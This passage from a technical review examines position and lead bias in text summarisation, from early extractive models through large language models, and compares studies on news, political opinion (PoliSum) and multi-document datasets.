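Reversing an article disrupts its flow, though neighbouring sentences stay together, but it keeps the important sentences in a predictable place. BanditSum scored 33.59 when trained and tested on reversed articles, almost as high as on ordinary ones, so it depended on position rather than flow. The extractor trained on shuffled text scored roughly 30 on every version, which is a fair estimate of what it could do from content alone. That score is below Lead-3's on ordinary news.

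Researchers can also separate position from content inside a model. A Transformer extractor receives each sentence as the sum of a content vector and a position vector. *Searching for Effective Neural Extractive Summarization* (2019) varied the proportions of the two and found that scores on CNN/DailyMail dropped by a large margin without the position vector. Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, removed each in turn. Their complete extractor averaged 32.27 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 29.24 without position and 31.29 without content, so position alone came within a point of the complete extractor. On XSum, which none of the three versions had trained on, the one without position did best, scoring 11.42 against 10.32 for the complete extractor and 9.91 for the position-only one.

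### How far position explains summaries outside news

Whether such a habit does any harm depends on what the extractor has to summarise next. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, applied simple selection rules to nine datasets and compared the results with an oracle extract. One rule took the first sentences of the document. Others chose by importance, meaning the sentences most similar to the rest of the text, or by diversity, meaning sentences far apart in meaning. The table gives the percentage of the oracle's sentences that the opening contained, next to the percentage that a random choice would find:

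| Dataset | Material | First sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | News | 37.8 | 9.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | News | 30.7 | 14.6 |
| XSum | News | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Reddit | Personal posts | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| PeerRead | Introductions of scientific papers | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| PubMed | Medical papers | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| AMI | Meetings | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| BookSum | Books | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| MScript | Film scripts | 0.7 | 0.1 |

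A document's opening strongly predicts the content of the reference summary on two of the news datasets and moderately predicts it on Reddit. XSum is also news, but its openings do hardly better than chance because of the way the dataset was built. For film scripts, the last sentences overlapped more with the references than the first ones did. Position does not fully predict the oracle's choices even on CNN/DailyMail, where position, importance and diversity together missed 49.4% of the oracle's sentences.

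In PubMed's medical papers, the first, middle and last sentences all score about the same as random ones (13.8, 12.3 and 14.0 against 13.0). An extractor therefore has little to gain from knowing a sentence's position in these papers, and shuffling may hurt performance mostly by removing context. This is a guess, because nobody ran the reversal test on PubMed.

Jung and colleagues also measured how closely existing summarisers matched each rule, and judged neural extractors fairly balanced. This holds for medical papers, where two of the three neural extractors matched the three rules about equally. On CNN/DailyMail, however, the three extractors' summaries had ROUGE overlaps of 68 to 86 with the opening and only 28 to 31 with either of the other rules.

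LexRank, an older method that ranks sentences by their similarity to the others and uses no reference summaries, scored 71 against the opening. Some lead bias may therefore come from the articles themselves, whose first sentences tend to mention what the rest is about. Designers can also introduce this bias. PacSum, which also uses no reference summaries, includes position in its ranking formula. According to *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information* (2021), it took 82.3% of its CNN/DailyMail sentences from the first three sentences of an article, compared with 21.4% for a method without position information.

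### Copying by abstractive models

Abstractive models trained on the same news showed a related pattern. See and colleagues' copying model could in principle draw on any part of an article, but it tended to copy long passages, and a summary of about 60 words has room for only a few. Balachandran, Pagnoni and colleagues (2020) rebuilt that model in *StructSum* and counted the source sentences from which its summaries copied more than three words in a row. They then added two components that link the article's sentences. One learns a tree of dependencies between sentences, and the other connects sentences that mention the same person or thing.

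| Summary | Source sentences copied from | Average length of a copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 12.1% | 16.61 words |
| StructSum | 24.0% | 9.13 words |
| Human reference | 16.7% | 5.07 words |

StructSum doubled the share of the article that its summaries drew on, with summaries only about five words longer. Its coverage was well above that of the human references, which copied from fewer sentences and in shorter pieces, so higher coverage isn't necessarily an improvement.

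The count is also a weak measure of position. Balachandran and colleagues plotted which sentences the copied words came from. StructSum relied only slightly less than the original model on the first five sentences, and both relied on them more than the references did. Much of the rise from 12.1% to 24.0% is therefore probably due to shorter copied passages, which fit material from more sentences into the same space.

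### Training against the lead

Grenander and colleagues based their first remedy on the even scores of the extractor trained on shuffled articles. In multi-stage training, the extractor makes two passes through shuffled articles, so that it has to learn from content, and then two through the original articles, where it can learn how much weight to give position. BanditSum's ROUGE-1 score stayed at 41.68, however, and the share of its sentences that came from the lead rose slightly, from 69.87% to 70.77%. The later training on ordinary news seems to have restored any lead bias that the shuffling had removed.

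Their other remedy, an auxiliary loss, adds a penalty during training. BanditSum tended to settle early on scores close to 0 or 1, after which it hardly tried other sentences. The penalty pulls its scores towards an estimate of how useful each sentence is:

1. Score each sentence of the article against the reference summary with ROUGE.
2. Divide each score by the total, so that the scores form a distribution *P* that adds up to 1.
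3. Turn the extractor's own sentence scores into a distribution *M* in the same way.
4. Add a small multiple of the distance between the two to the training loss.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the extractor gives little weight to a sentence that the reference supports:

$$D(P \parallel M) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}$$

Suppose an article has four sentences with *P* = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2), and the extractor's distribution is *M* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05). The divergence is about 0.18. The underweighted fourth sentence contributes the most, 0.28, while the overweighted first sentence lowers the total by 0.16. Training therefore pushes weight towards the end of this article. If an article's opening matched the reference best, the same penalty would favour the opening.

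Xing and colleagues removed position from the extractor's internal representation of a sentence. Their adversarial training sets two networks against each other:

1. Train the extractor on news as usual.
2. Freeze it, and train a position predictor to guess from the extractor's vector for a sentence which tenth of the article the sentence comes from.
3. Freeze the predictor and train the extractor again. It must still choose the right sentences, but it must also make the predictor's guesses spread evenly over the ten tenths.
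4. Train a new predictor and repeat.

In step 3, choosing sentences has a weight of 0.9 and confusing the predictor has a weight of 0.1. New predictors are necessary because, with only one, the extractor kept the position information and encoded it in a form that predictor couldn't decode. In each round, the extractor is trained against a randomly chosen predictor from those trained so far, which makes it harder to hide the information this way.

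Grenander and colleagues tested their remedies with BanditSum, and Xing and colleagues tested theirs with the Transformer. Both used the whole CNN/DailyMail test set and three subsets of 100 articles, in which the oracle's sentences came early, near the median position or late. The subsets differ slightly between the two studies. The figures are averages of the three ROUGE scores.

| Summariser | All articles | Early | Middle | Late |
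|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanditSum | 32.82 | 43.10 | 32.65 | 21.63 |
| BanditSum with auxiliary loss | 32.98 | 42.63 | 33.05 | 21.96 |
| Transformer | 32.27 | 44.30 | 31.91 | 22.65 |
| Transformer with shuffled pre-training | 32.27 | 42.69 | 31.91 | 22.99 |
| Transformer with adversarial training | 32.18 | 42.67 | 32.18 | 22.85 |

The auxiliary loss raised the overall score by a small but statistically significant amount and cut the share of lead sentences from 69.87% to 65.13%. It raised scores on late articles by 0.33 points and lowered them on early ones by 0.47. Adversarial training raised scores on late articles by 0.20 but lowered them on early ones by 1.63 and overall by 0.09. It also raised the XSum score from 10.32 to 10.61. Leaving out the position vector had given a higher XSum score, 11.42, but lowered the CNN/DailyMail score by three points.

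These gains are small compared with the oracle's scores of 42 to 44 on the late articles, about twice those of any extractor. Some of the loss on early articles may be unavoidable, because an extractor that looks further down will sometimes pass over a good opening. Lead-3 beat every trained extractor on these articles, scoring 46.17 in one study and 49.33 in the other. Grenander and colleagues suspected that it would be better to predict from each article whether its lead is enough, which neither remedy does. A cruder version of their penalty, which only discouraged extreme scores and ignored the references, did better than the auxiliary loss on late articles (22.12) and worse on early ones (41.96). The guidance from the references may therefore have mattered less than the extra exploration.

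*Conditional Neural Generation using Sub-Aspect Functions for Extractive News Summarization* (2020) gave users control over the trade-off by training an extractor with codes that make it favour importance, diversity or position. Shuffling the test articles badly hurt the position setting and an ordinary BERT-based extractor, but hurt the other two settings far less. On AMI meetings, the importance setting scored 34.81 on ROUGE-1, compared with 26.91 for the ordinary extractor.

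### The lead as a free training target

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Make Lead Bias in Your Favor*, instead used lead bias to train a summariser. If the opening of a news article often summarises the rest, it can serve as a ready-made rough summary. They removed the first three sentences from each article and trained a model to generate them from the remaining text, so the model could not simply copy the opening.

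Many news openings are unsuitable as training summaries. Some are teasers, and others give facts that the rest of the article takes for granted. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept an article only if at least 65% of the content words in its first three sentences appeared again later. This filter alone removed 83.2% of the articles they had collected, and all the filters together removed about 95%. They used the remaining 21.4 million articles to further train BART and T5, two general-purpose text generators. They then tested both models on six news datasets without training them on any of the datasets' own summaries.

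BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 32.83 to 40.52 on CNN/DailyMail and from 19.26 to 26.18 on XSum. In a human evaluation on XSum, its relevance rating rose from 3.33 to 4.25 out of 5, while the reference summaries scored 4.79. But T5's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 39.68 to 38.47.

It is less clear that the training removed lead bias. On XSum the retrained BART used more word sequences that did not appear in the article's leading sentences, which Zhu and colleagues took as evidence that it had not learned to copy the lead. But XSum is the dataset where copying scores worst against the references. On CNN/DailyMail the retrained BART beat Lead-3 by only 0.18 points. In the paper's example from that dataset, the model's summary is the article's first three sentences with one clause removed.

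### Language models and benchmarks since 2021

Large language models have since taken over most of this work, and they can summarise without training on pairs of articles and references. Chhabra and colleagues therefore studied position bias in models that follow an instruction rather than in trained extractors. These models still favour the beginning of the source, but only slightly on some measures. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports average similarities of 0.828 to 0.860 between summaries and the beginning of the source, compared with 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Shuffled training still involves a trade-off. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), training language models on shuffled documents reduced their position bias but lowered the quality of their evidence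 and citations.

Many benchmarks still reward summaries taken from an article's opening. In *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?*, Khan, Mohd and colleagues (2026) adapted an older extractor to Hindi news. It isn't a neural summariser like those discussed above, but its simplicity makes the benchmark easier to examine. It scores each sentence by adding up seven features, including length, number of proper nouns, similarity to the rest of the article and position. They tested it with three-sentence summaries on 200 articles from each of two datasets, XL-Sum and ILSUM.

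On XL-Sum, the full extractor had a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.186. Position alone scored 0.228, the same as Lead-3, because ranking sentences by position selects the first three. Without position, the extractor scored 0.182. When Khan and colleagues tuned the weights on separate articles, the score kept rising as they gave position more weight. The best setting only tied with Lead-3 on XL-Sum (0.231 each) and fell just short of it on ILSUM (0.516 against 0.522).

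In one of their examples, a report on a cricket match between India and Bangladesh, the extractor without position picked out the squad lists, which its other features favoured because they are long and full of proper nouns. The reference summary gave the fixture and the state of the series, both of which were in the opening.

Khan and colleagues blame the references, and for ILSUM they have a strong case. Lead-3 reaches a ROUGE-2 score of 0.451 there, which would be nearly impossible unless the references repeated the opening almost word for word. On such a benchmark, an extractor would lose points for selecting an important fact from the tenth sentence. The case is weaker for XL-Sum, where Lead-3's ROUGE-2 score is only 0.058 and three random sentences score 0.200 on ROUGE-1, better than the full extractor. The extractor's features were bad at finding important sentences, so fairer references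 might not have helped.

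## Extraction by document order in small models, large models and human summaries

Favouring the opening of the input is harder to justify when the input is a set of documents, but early neural multi-document summarisers seem to have done so. In *Corpora Evaluation and System Bias Detection in Multi-document Summarization*, Dey, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) joined each set into one long text for the neural abstractive models, cut the text into thirds and measured how much each third had in common with the summary. Between the first third and the second, this measure changed by 55% for those models and by an average of 40% for extractive systems such as LexRank.

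Dividing the input into thirds is a crude way to measure the effect of document order, because in a set of two documents the middle third includes parts of both. Neural systems of that period also commonly read only the first few hundred tokens of their input, so they may not have processed the later documents at all. A better test would use input that the model can read in full, with documents in an order unrelated to their importance. PoliSum, the political dataset that Deas and McKeown published in 2024 and revised in 2025, comes close to meeting both conditions.

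### The PoliSum test

PoliSum takes its texts from The Flip Side, a website that collects short passages by American political commentators on a disputed issue and adds one summary of the left's view and one of the right's. The dataset has 907 topics from September 2018 to January 2024. An average topic has 9.6 passages, half from each side, totalling about 1,300 tokens, roughly the length of a news article. On the Hollywood strike, for example, one left-leaning passage warns that AI could take over formulaic television writing, and a right-leaning one blames the studios' casting policies for driving viewers away.

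The model gets unlabelled passages from both sides in one input and has to summarise one side at a time, so half of the input is irrelevant to each summary. Deas and McKeown shuffled the passages within each side, then alternated left and right passages as far as the number on each side allowed. They averaged the results of the left-first and right-first runs.

The large language models were instructed to write a single short sentence, so cutting each summary to its first sentence probably removed little from their output. This truncation matters more for BART, which had learned to write several sentences of news highlights and received no instruction.

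The test covered ten models. The three smallest, BART, T5 and Flan-T5, each had fewer than a billion parameters. The others were Mistral-7B, two sizes of Vicuna, two sizes of Llama-3, the much larger Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o. An eleventh, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was tested on an easier version, where the input contained only the passages of the side to be summarised. All the models picked the most probable next token at each step, which avoided random variation in their wording.

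### The decline with position

Extraction coverage fell almost steadily from the first passage to the last, and every model took significantly more from the first passage than from those after it. The trend was similar in summaries of the left and of the right. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 and GPT-4o had the flattest curves, but both still drew more on early passages than the human references did. Mistral-7B was the most biased, more so than BART, T5 and Flan-T5, which are about a tenth of its size or smaller.

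Deas and McKeown plotted these curves with 95% confidence bands and printed no values for single positions. Their results therefore support a rough ranking of the models, but not a statement such as "GPT-4o's coverage falls by so many points". They did print overall figures for three of the models and the references:

| Summaries | Overall extraction coverage | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
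| Human references | 0.68 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 48.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.72 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 39.7 |

GPT-4o offers the cleanest comparison with people because it shares about the same proportion of its words with the input as the editors did. Its steeper curve therefore can't come from copying more in general. Mistral shares far more of its words with the input, which raises its whole curve and gives it more copied text to concentrate on the passages it copies from most. Some of its steepness may therefore come from its writing style.

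The human curve does not show how evenly each summary drew on its passages. The Flip Side's editors never saw the shuffled order, so a passage's place in it cannot have influenced what they wrote. If an editor based every summary entirely on the strongest of ten passages, shuffling would put that passage in each of the ten places about equally often, and the editor's average curve would be flat.

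The human references are therefore a control, because they give the curve of a summariser that chose by content alone. That curve includes any tilt that comes from the data, for instance because only the larger topics have a tenth passage. A model with a steeper curve is responding to position. Testing whether people have a position bias of their own would require giving editors the passages in a controlled order.

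### Model size

The largest models had the flattest curves, but the rest did not rank by size. Mistral-7B, with seven billion parameters, did worse than models with under one billion. The model families also differ in training data, tuning and how much they copy, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of size itself.

The small models' gentler curves are not a sign of better reading, because a summary that has little to do with any passage can also produce a fairly flat curve. On summaries of the left, T5 scored 12.0 out of 100 and BART 21.0 on the faithfulness metric AlignScore, compared with 30.1 for Mistral and 41.0 for GPT-4o.

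Mistral, T5 and Flan-T5 had trouble telling the two sides apart, taking about as much from the opposing side's passages as from those of the side they were summarising. This makes position bias more harmful than in ordinary news, since a model that relies heavily on the first passage may report one side's view as the other's. Consistent with this concern, in an easier version of the test where the input held only left-leaning passages, Mistral's AlignScore on summaries of the left rose from 30.1 to 52.1, while GPT-4o's rose only from 41.0 to 44.2.

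Drawing more evenly on the input did not guarantee more word overlap with the references. On summaries of the left, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 28.0 on ROUGE-1 and the 70-billion version 23.1, although the larger model spread its attention more evenly. Six political science students ranked the summaries differently when rating them on a four-point scale. GPT-4o averaged 3.2 for matching the passages' stance, the references 2.9 and Mistral 2.4. The references did worst on reasoning, with 1.8 against GPT-4o's 2.9, probably because a sentence of twenty tokens has little room for reasons. Human summaries are a good control for position here, but model summaries can be rated higher in quality.

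Model size was also a poor guide to fairness in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), which compared 13 models on political news and found no significant effect of document order. PoliSum's models are now old, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may rely less on early text. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when reasoning models answer questions about several documents, their results vary less with the position of the relevant document. This is only a hint about summaries, because finding one answer is a different task from deciding what to use from ten passages.

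### Length and emotive language

The same study examined two other features that might lead a summariser to take more from a passage. For length, Deas and McKeown grouped the passages by length percentile and measured coverage using only terms found in a single passage. Models took slightly more from longer passages than the references did. The difference between the longest and shortest groups was statistically significant for every model except Flan-T5.

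They judged this effect weaker than the effect of position. That may well be right, but the position analysis counted all shared words while the length analysis counted only unique ones, so the two sets of curves are on different scales.

Deas and McKeown measured emotive language with a lexicon that rates words by arousal, meaning how excited or agitated a word is. They expected more extraction from heated passages, but models took less from both the calmest and the most heated passages than from those in between. The reference summaries followed the same pattern more weakly, and the largest models were the least affected. Deas and McKeown suggest that passages at the extremes hold views far from the rest, which both models and people find hard to fit into a single sentence.

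Neither feature can explain the decline with position, because the order was random and a long or heated passage was as likely to come last on its side as first.

### What the design can and cannot establish

The study's strength is that shuffling separates position from importance on average across 907 topics. But it does not move a given passage through every position, so it can't show how much a particular summary would have changed.

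The average input was about 1,300 tokens, so truncation cannot explain the decline in models with windows of several thousand tokens. Position bias therefore does not require a long context. BART's window holds only 1,024 tokens, so the last passages of an average topic would not fit, and truncation may partly explain its low coverage of late passages.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it relies on shared words. In the references, 86.8% of the pairs of adjacent words and 97.5% of the three-word sequences do not occur in the passages, so the references' coverage of 0.68 must consist mostly of scattered single words. Language models' summaries can be similar. A follow-up study, *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025), found that 93% of the four-word sequences in summaries by Llama-3.1 8B were new. Chance overlap between single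 words probably makes the decline look proportionally smaller than it is.

The models' summaries were at least twice as long as the references, which complicates the comparison with people in two ways. First, an opening such as "The left argues that", which would match almost any passage, makes up a larger share of a reference of about twenty tokens than of a model's sentence of forty or fifty. Second, a longer sentence has room for material from more passages, which should flatten a model's curve. The models' summaries still leaned more on the early passages, so their extra length probably didn't cause the bias.

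The one-sentence limit mainly affects how far the result applies outside this test. Ri and colleagues had annotators mark the key points in the source passages, at most one per passage, and then check which ones the summaries included. The average Llama-3.1 8B summary included 1.3 key points, left out 3.1, and added 0.8 points that the passages did not support. Such a summary draws on only one or two passages, so the position curve mostly reflects where those passages appeared. Longer summaries might show a gentler decline.

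All the texts are American opinion pieces in English from one website. Opinion pieces on the same side often make different arguments, so a summariser that stops early misses some of them. News reports on the same event repeat one another, so a summariser that relies on the first report may lose much less.

### How few documents cover a human summary

Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, measured how much the human summaries in standard datasets need more than one source. They began with nine Multi-News topics of four articles each, in which annotators had already matched every claim in the reference summary with the same claim in the articles. One article was enough to cover 70% of the summary's claims, and two covered 95%. If each claim had appeared in only one article, with the claims spread evenly, the figures would have been 25%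 and 50%.

Their example of a summary that does need several sources is about global warming. All three documents report that Arctic ice is melting, but only the first mentions the threat to the region's indigenous people, and only the third gives the rise in sea level. A summary with all three facts needs the first and third documents but not the second.

Since nine topics are too few to judge a dataset, Wolhandler and colleagues automated the procedure:

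1. Use a language tool to split the summary and all the documents into propositions.
2. Match summary propositions with document propositions, using a model trained on human matches.
3. Find the document that covers the most summary propositions, then add whichever document covers the most of what remains, and so on.
4. After each addition, record the share covered, taking what all the documents cover together as 100%.

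Step 4 leaves out any claim in the summary that matches no document, so invented content does not distort the result. The dispersion score adds up the shares left uncovered at each step and divides by ten. With cov*ₖ* as the percentage that the best *k* documents cover, out of *n*:

$$\text{Dispersion} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(100 - \text{cov}_k\right)$$

For the nine annotated topics, coverage of 70% after one article and 95% after two leaves 30 and 5 points uncovered. If the third article supplied the rest, the score would be 35/10 = 3.5. A summary that one document covers completely scores zero.

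| Dataset | Documents per topic | Summary length in tokens | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 (Wikipedia's current events pages) | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| Multi-News | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| TAC (Text Analysis Conference, 2008 to 2011) | 10 | 100 | 5.4 |
| DUC 2003–04 | 10 | 102 | 6.6 |
| DUC 2001–02 | 10 | 235 | 10.2 |
| DUC 2005 | 30 | 250 | 13.4 |
| DUC 2006–07 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

Multi-News's score of 1.8 means that the uncovered shares add up to 18 percentage points on average, so the best single article covers at least 82% of the traceable content. For WCEP-10, the best article covers at least 99%, even though each topic has ten documents.

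Short summaries and small source sets both lower the scores. Short summaries contain only the main facts, which most of the sources report, so WCEP-10's single-sentence summaries need just one document. Small sets limit how many articles a summary can draw on. By Fabbri and colleagues' counts, 23,894 of Multi-News's 44,972 training sets (53%) have only two articles, and the better of two articles always covers at least half. Length and set size don't explain everything, because the DUC summaries from 2001 and 2002 are only slightly longer than Multi-News's but score more than five times as high. Scores also vary widely between topics within each dataset. In Multi-News the standard deviation is 2.3, larger than the average, so some of its summaries combine several articles.

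Other measurements point to uneven use of the source documents. Dey and colleagues counted how many of a summary's facts occur in each document and took the variance across documents, so a higher score means more uneven use. Multi-News scored 3.8, DUC 2.64 and TAC 2.9. The comparison is loose because longer summaries contain more facts, which allows larger differences. The highest score, 5.2, came from a set of Yahoo question threads, with the best answer as the reference.

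*Which Information Matters?* (2024) uses a method from information theory to separate information the sources share from information found in only one of them. In the human-written Multi-News summaries, shared information scored 0.48, unique information scored 0.30, and information that emerges only from combining sources scored zero.

These measures do not show which documents an editor read or preferred, since several documents may state the same fact. The calculation also does not use document order, so the best single article in a Multi-News set may be in any position. Human summaries can depend heavily on one document without favouring a particular position.

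A model's summary can therefore draw on its sources as unevenly as the human one and still be unbiased, provided it does not rely mainly on the first document simply because it comes first. Unevenness alone is not evidence of position bias, which is why the shuffled order in PoliSum is useful.

It takes fewer source documents to cover the content of an automated summary than that of a human one. Wolhandler and colleagues scored five systems on this, including LexRank and the copying model of See and colleagues, and called the gap between these systems and the human references slight. The gap looks larger on DUC 2004, where the references scored 7.2 and the systems 2.5 to 4.7. On TAC 2011 the references scored 4.6 and the systems 1.9 to 3.9. The standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages, and all five systems predate the current generation of language models, so these figures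 describe small models and earlier methods. A summariser that took everything from one document would score zero wherever that document came in the input, so a low score is consistent with lead bias but doesn't prove it.

The method also has trouble with summaries that draw a conclusion from conflicting sources. When Wolhandler and colleagues tried it on reviews of medical studies, the matching model missed claims that were written out in full in one text and abbreviated in the other. Many summary statements also matched no single study because they followed only from several studies together. A political summary reporting that a party is divided would cause the same problem, so the news figures don't show how many passages a PoliSum reference needs.

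The low dispersion of the news datasets has a consequence for training. Wolhandler and colleagues trained PRIMERA, a summariser designed for several documents, either on all the documents of each topic or on only the one or two that cover the reference best. They made the same selection for the test documents. The figures are ROUGE-2:

| Dataset | All documents | Best document | Best two documents |
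|---|---|---|---|
| DUC | 8.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| TAC | 10.0 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| Multi-News | 19.4 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| WCEP-10 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 |

The selection uses the reference summary, which no summariser has in practice, so the single-document results overstate how well a summariser could do with one document. They still show that a model can ignore all but one document and score almost as well on Multi-News and WCEP-10, so a good score on these datasets is not evidence that the model used the later documents.

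## Where language models draw from in single and long texts

Deas and McKeown could shuffle their passages because each one stood alone. Shuffling the sentences of a single article makes it incoherent, so researchers usually compare the parts of the article that a model draws on with those that human summaries draw on. The result then depends on how they trace the content and whether human summaries are a suitable standard. Much of the disagreement about large language models stems from these two choices.

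### The opening of the source and the ends of the window

Ravaut and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with six models and ten datasets. Five datasets have texts short enough to fit in every model's context window: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Reddit posts, chat dialogues (SAMSum) and sets of scientific abstracts (Multi-XScience). The other five have long inputs: scientific papers from ArXiv and PubMed, government reports (GovReport), television transcripts (SummScreenFD) and sets of news articles (Multi-News). The researchers dropped the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 from the long-input datasets because it did very badly on them, which left 55 combinations of model and dataset.

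They first located pairs of adjacent words. The human references favoured the opening on every dataset except XSum and Reddit. The models favoured the first 20% of the source more than the references did on all ten datasets. In 51 of the 55 combinations of model and dataset, the model's distribution differed significantly from the references'. Three of the four exceptions involved SAMSum, whose dialogues average only 127 words, and the fourth was Flan-UL2 on XSum.

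In the second analysis, which covered only text that fit in the context window, summaries drew on sentences from the first and last tenths much more often than on the rest. On PubMed and the television transcripts, every model's curve was U-shaped. The importance of the final sentences is a poor explanation for the rise at the end. The windows ranged from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the last tenth of the visible text fell at different points in the same transcript for different models, and it would be odd if all those points were important.

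Ravaut and colleagues found similar position bias whether the model sampled from the likely next tokens or always took the most probable one. The bias was stronger in Llama-2 models without instruction training.

### Scores when the important content comes late

Ravaut and colleagues also correlated the average position of the important content, located using the references, with five quality scores. Three compare the summary with the reference: ROUGE-2, BERTScore and A3CU, which checks for the reference's individual facts. The other two, which need no reference, are SummaC, which tests whether the source supports the summary, and a general rating from GPT-3.5. The table gives the range of the models' average correlations. A negative correlation means that scores tend to be lower when the important content comes later.

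| Score | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | −0.06 to −0.13 | −0.10 to −0.32 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 to −0.19 | −0.13 to −0.41 |
| A3CU | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.15 to −0.21 |
| SummaC | 0.10 to 0.29 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 rating | −0.06 to 0.02 | −0.34 to 0.01 |

The link is weak for most models but strong for Mistral-7B, whose ROUGE-2 correlation reached −0.59 on government reports. On Reddit posts, every model's ROUGE-2 correlation was between −0.07 and 0.07.

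The split between the two kinds of score makes sense if the models select the wrong content but report it correctly. A summary of the opening paragraphs agrees with the source no matter where the important facts are, but it agrees less with a reference summary that draws on later paragraphs.

Ravaut and colleagues, however, measured position in words from the start of the source. Important content therefore gets a later position in a long article than in a short one, even at the same relative depth, and the correlations mix position with length. This may be why SummaC rises so steeply on XSum, by 0.59 for GPT-3.5, since a longer article has more sentences that could support a claim. Length may also explain some of the negative correlations, because longer articles are harder to match to a short reference. The next section describes an experiment that avoids this problem by moving one relevant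 document through the input.

They also truncated ArXiv papers and government reports to lengths from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. Scores levelled off or fell beyond 4,000 tokens. This could be because the models neglect later text or because the later pages add little to a summary.

### XSum and the effect of the reference

Chhabra and colleagues found much less bias when they measured the distance between the positions that model summaries and reference summaries draw from. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly-v2 on CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Reddit and News, a set of 1,000 news articles. Outside XSum, the distances were small except for Dolly's on Reddit, which was large. On XSum, the models drew heavily on the first segments of the article, whereas the references appeared to draw evenly on all segments.

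Chhabra and colleagues suggest that extreme compression causes the bias, since one sentence has to summarise an article of up to 286 sentences. Their own averages are evidence against this. XSum articles average 19 sentences and their summaries 1, while Reddit posts average 22 sentences and their summaries 1.4. The News summaries are also one sentence long. Reddit requires about as much compression as XSum, but two of the three models showed little bias on it.

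A likelier cause is that XSum's references are the articles' own introductory sentences. A model given the rest of the article is still summarising a news story, so starting from the top is sensible. But the reference shares so few words with the remaining text that word matching may assign its sentences to positions almost at random.

Training on a dataset's own summaries seems to remove the gap. Flan-T5, a smaller relative of Flan-UL2, had a distance of only 0.015 on XSum, its lowest on the four datasets. In the other study, Flan-UL2 was the only model whose XSum curve closely matched the references. Ravaut and colleagues attribute this to better instruction training, but they also note that the Flan training collection includes XSum. Both models had probably learned from summaries of this type.

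Chhabra and colleagues found the same thing more directly with BART and Pegasus, another small summariser. Each had low position bias on the dataset it was trained on and high bias on the other three.

A model with more position bias can still score better. Across the five main models, the rank correlation between ROUGE and distance from the references' positions was 0.9 to 1.0 on XSum, so the most distant models scored highest. On News and Reddit it was −0.8 to −1.0. Five models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but ROUGE cannot replace measuring position.

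### Tracing by meaning instead of by words

Rahimi and colleagues present the main challenge to these findings. Their cross-encoder traces content by meaning, and it matched human annotations better than word matching did. They applied it to summaries by five models. The table gives the average position of the source sentences, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 the end.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
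|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Every model drew on later text than the references did, by 3 to 10% of the document's length. Every shift was statistically significant except Llama's on XSum. Models took 7 to 12% less of their content from the opening section and 5 to 9% more from the middle and later sections.

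This is the reverse of what Ravaut and colleagues found, though both studies tested GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral-7B on these three datasets. The method used to trace summaries back to the source affects the measured positions of both the references and the models' summaries. Bigram matching underweights the openings of articles. If it does so more for the references than for the models' summaries, the references will look less concentrated on the opening than they are, and the models will look biased by comparison.

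XSum fits this account well. Using word matching, Chhabra and colleagues found that its reference summaries draw evenly from the whole article, which would give an average position near 0.5. The cross-encoder gives an average of 0.31, and its positions on XSum were close to those that annotators marked by hand. Much of the strong lead bias reported on XSum may therefore come from misjudging where the references draw from. The claim that models favour the opening of short texts more than people do now looks doubtful.

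### Why a later average is not the absence of bias

Rahimi and colleagues also interpret the later averages as rational information seeking and balanced use of the document, but that doesn't follow. A program that picked sentences at random would average 0.5, later than all five models, so by this standard it would be the most balanced summariser, even though it ignored content completely. A model that draws more evenly from the document than the lead-heavy references do may be judging importance better than the editors did, or it may just have a flatter position preference of its own.

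The shifts also count as position bias under Chhabra and colleagues' definition, which uses the Wasserstein distance between distributions. This distance is never smaller than the difference between the distributions' averages, so a model whose average position is 0.10 later than the references' is at least 0.10 away from them.

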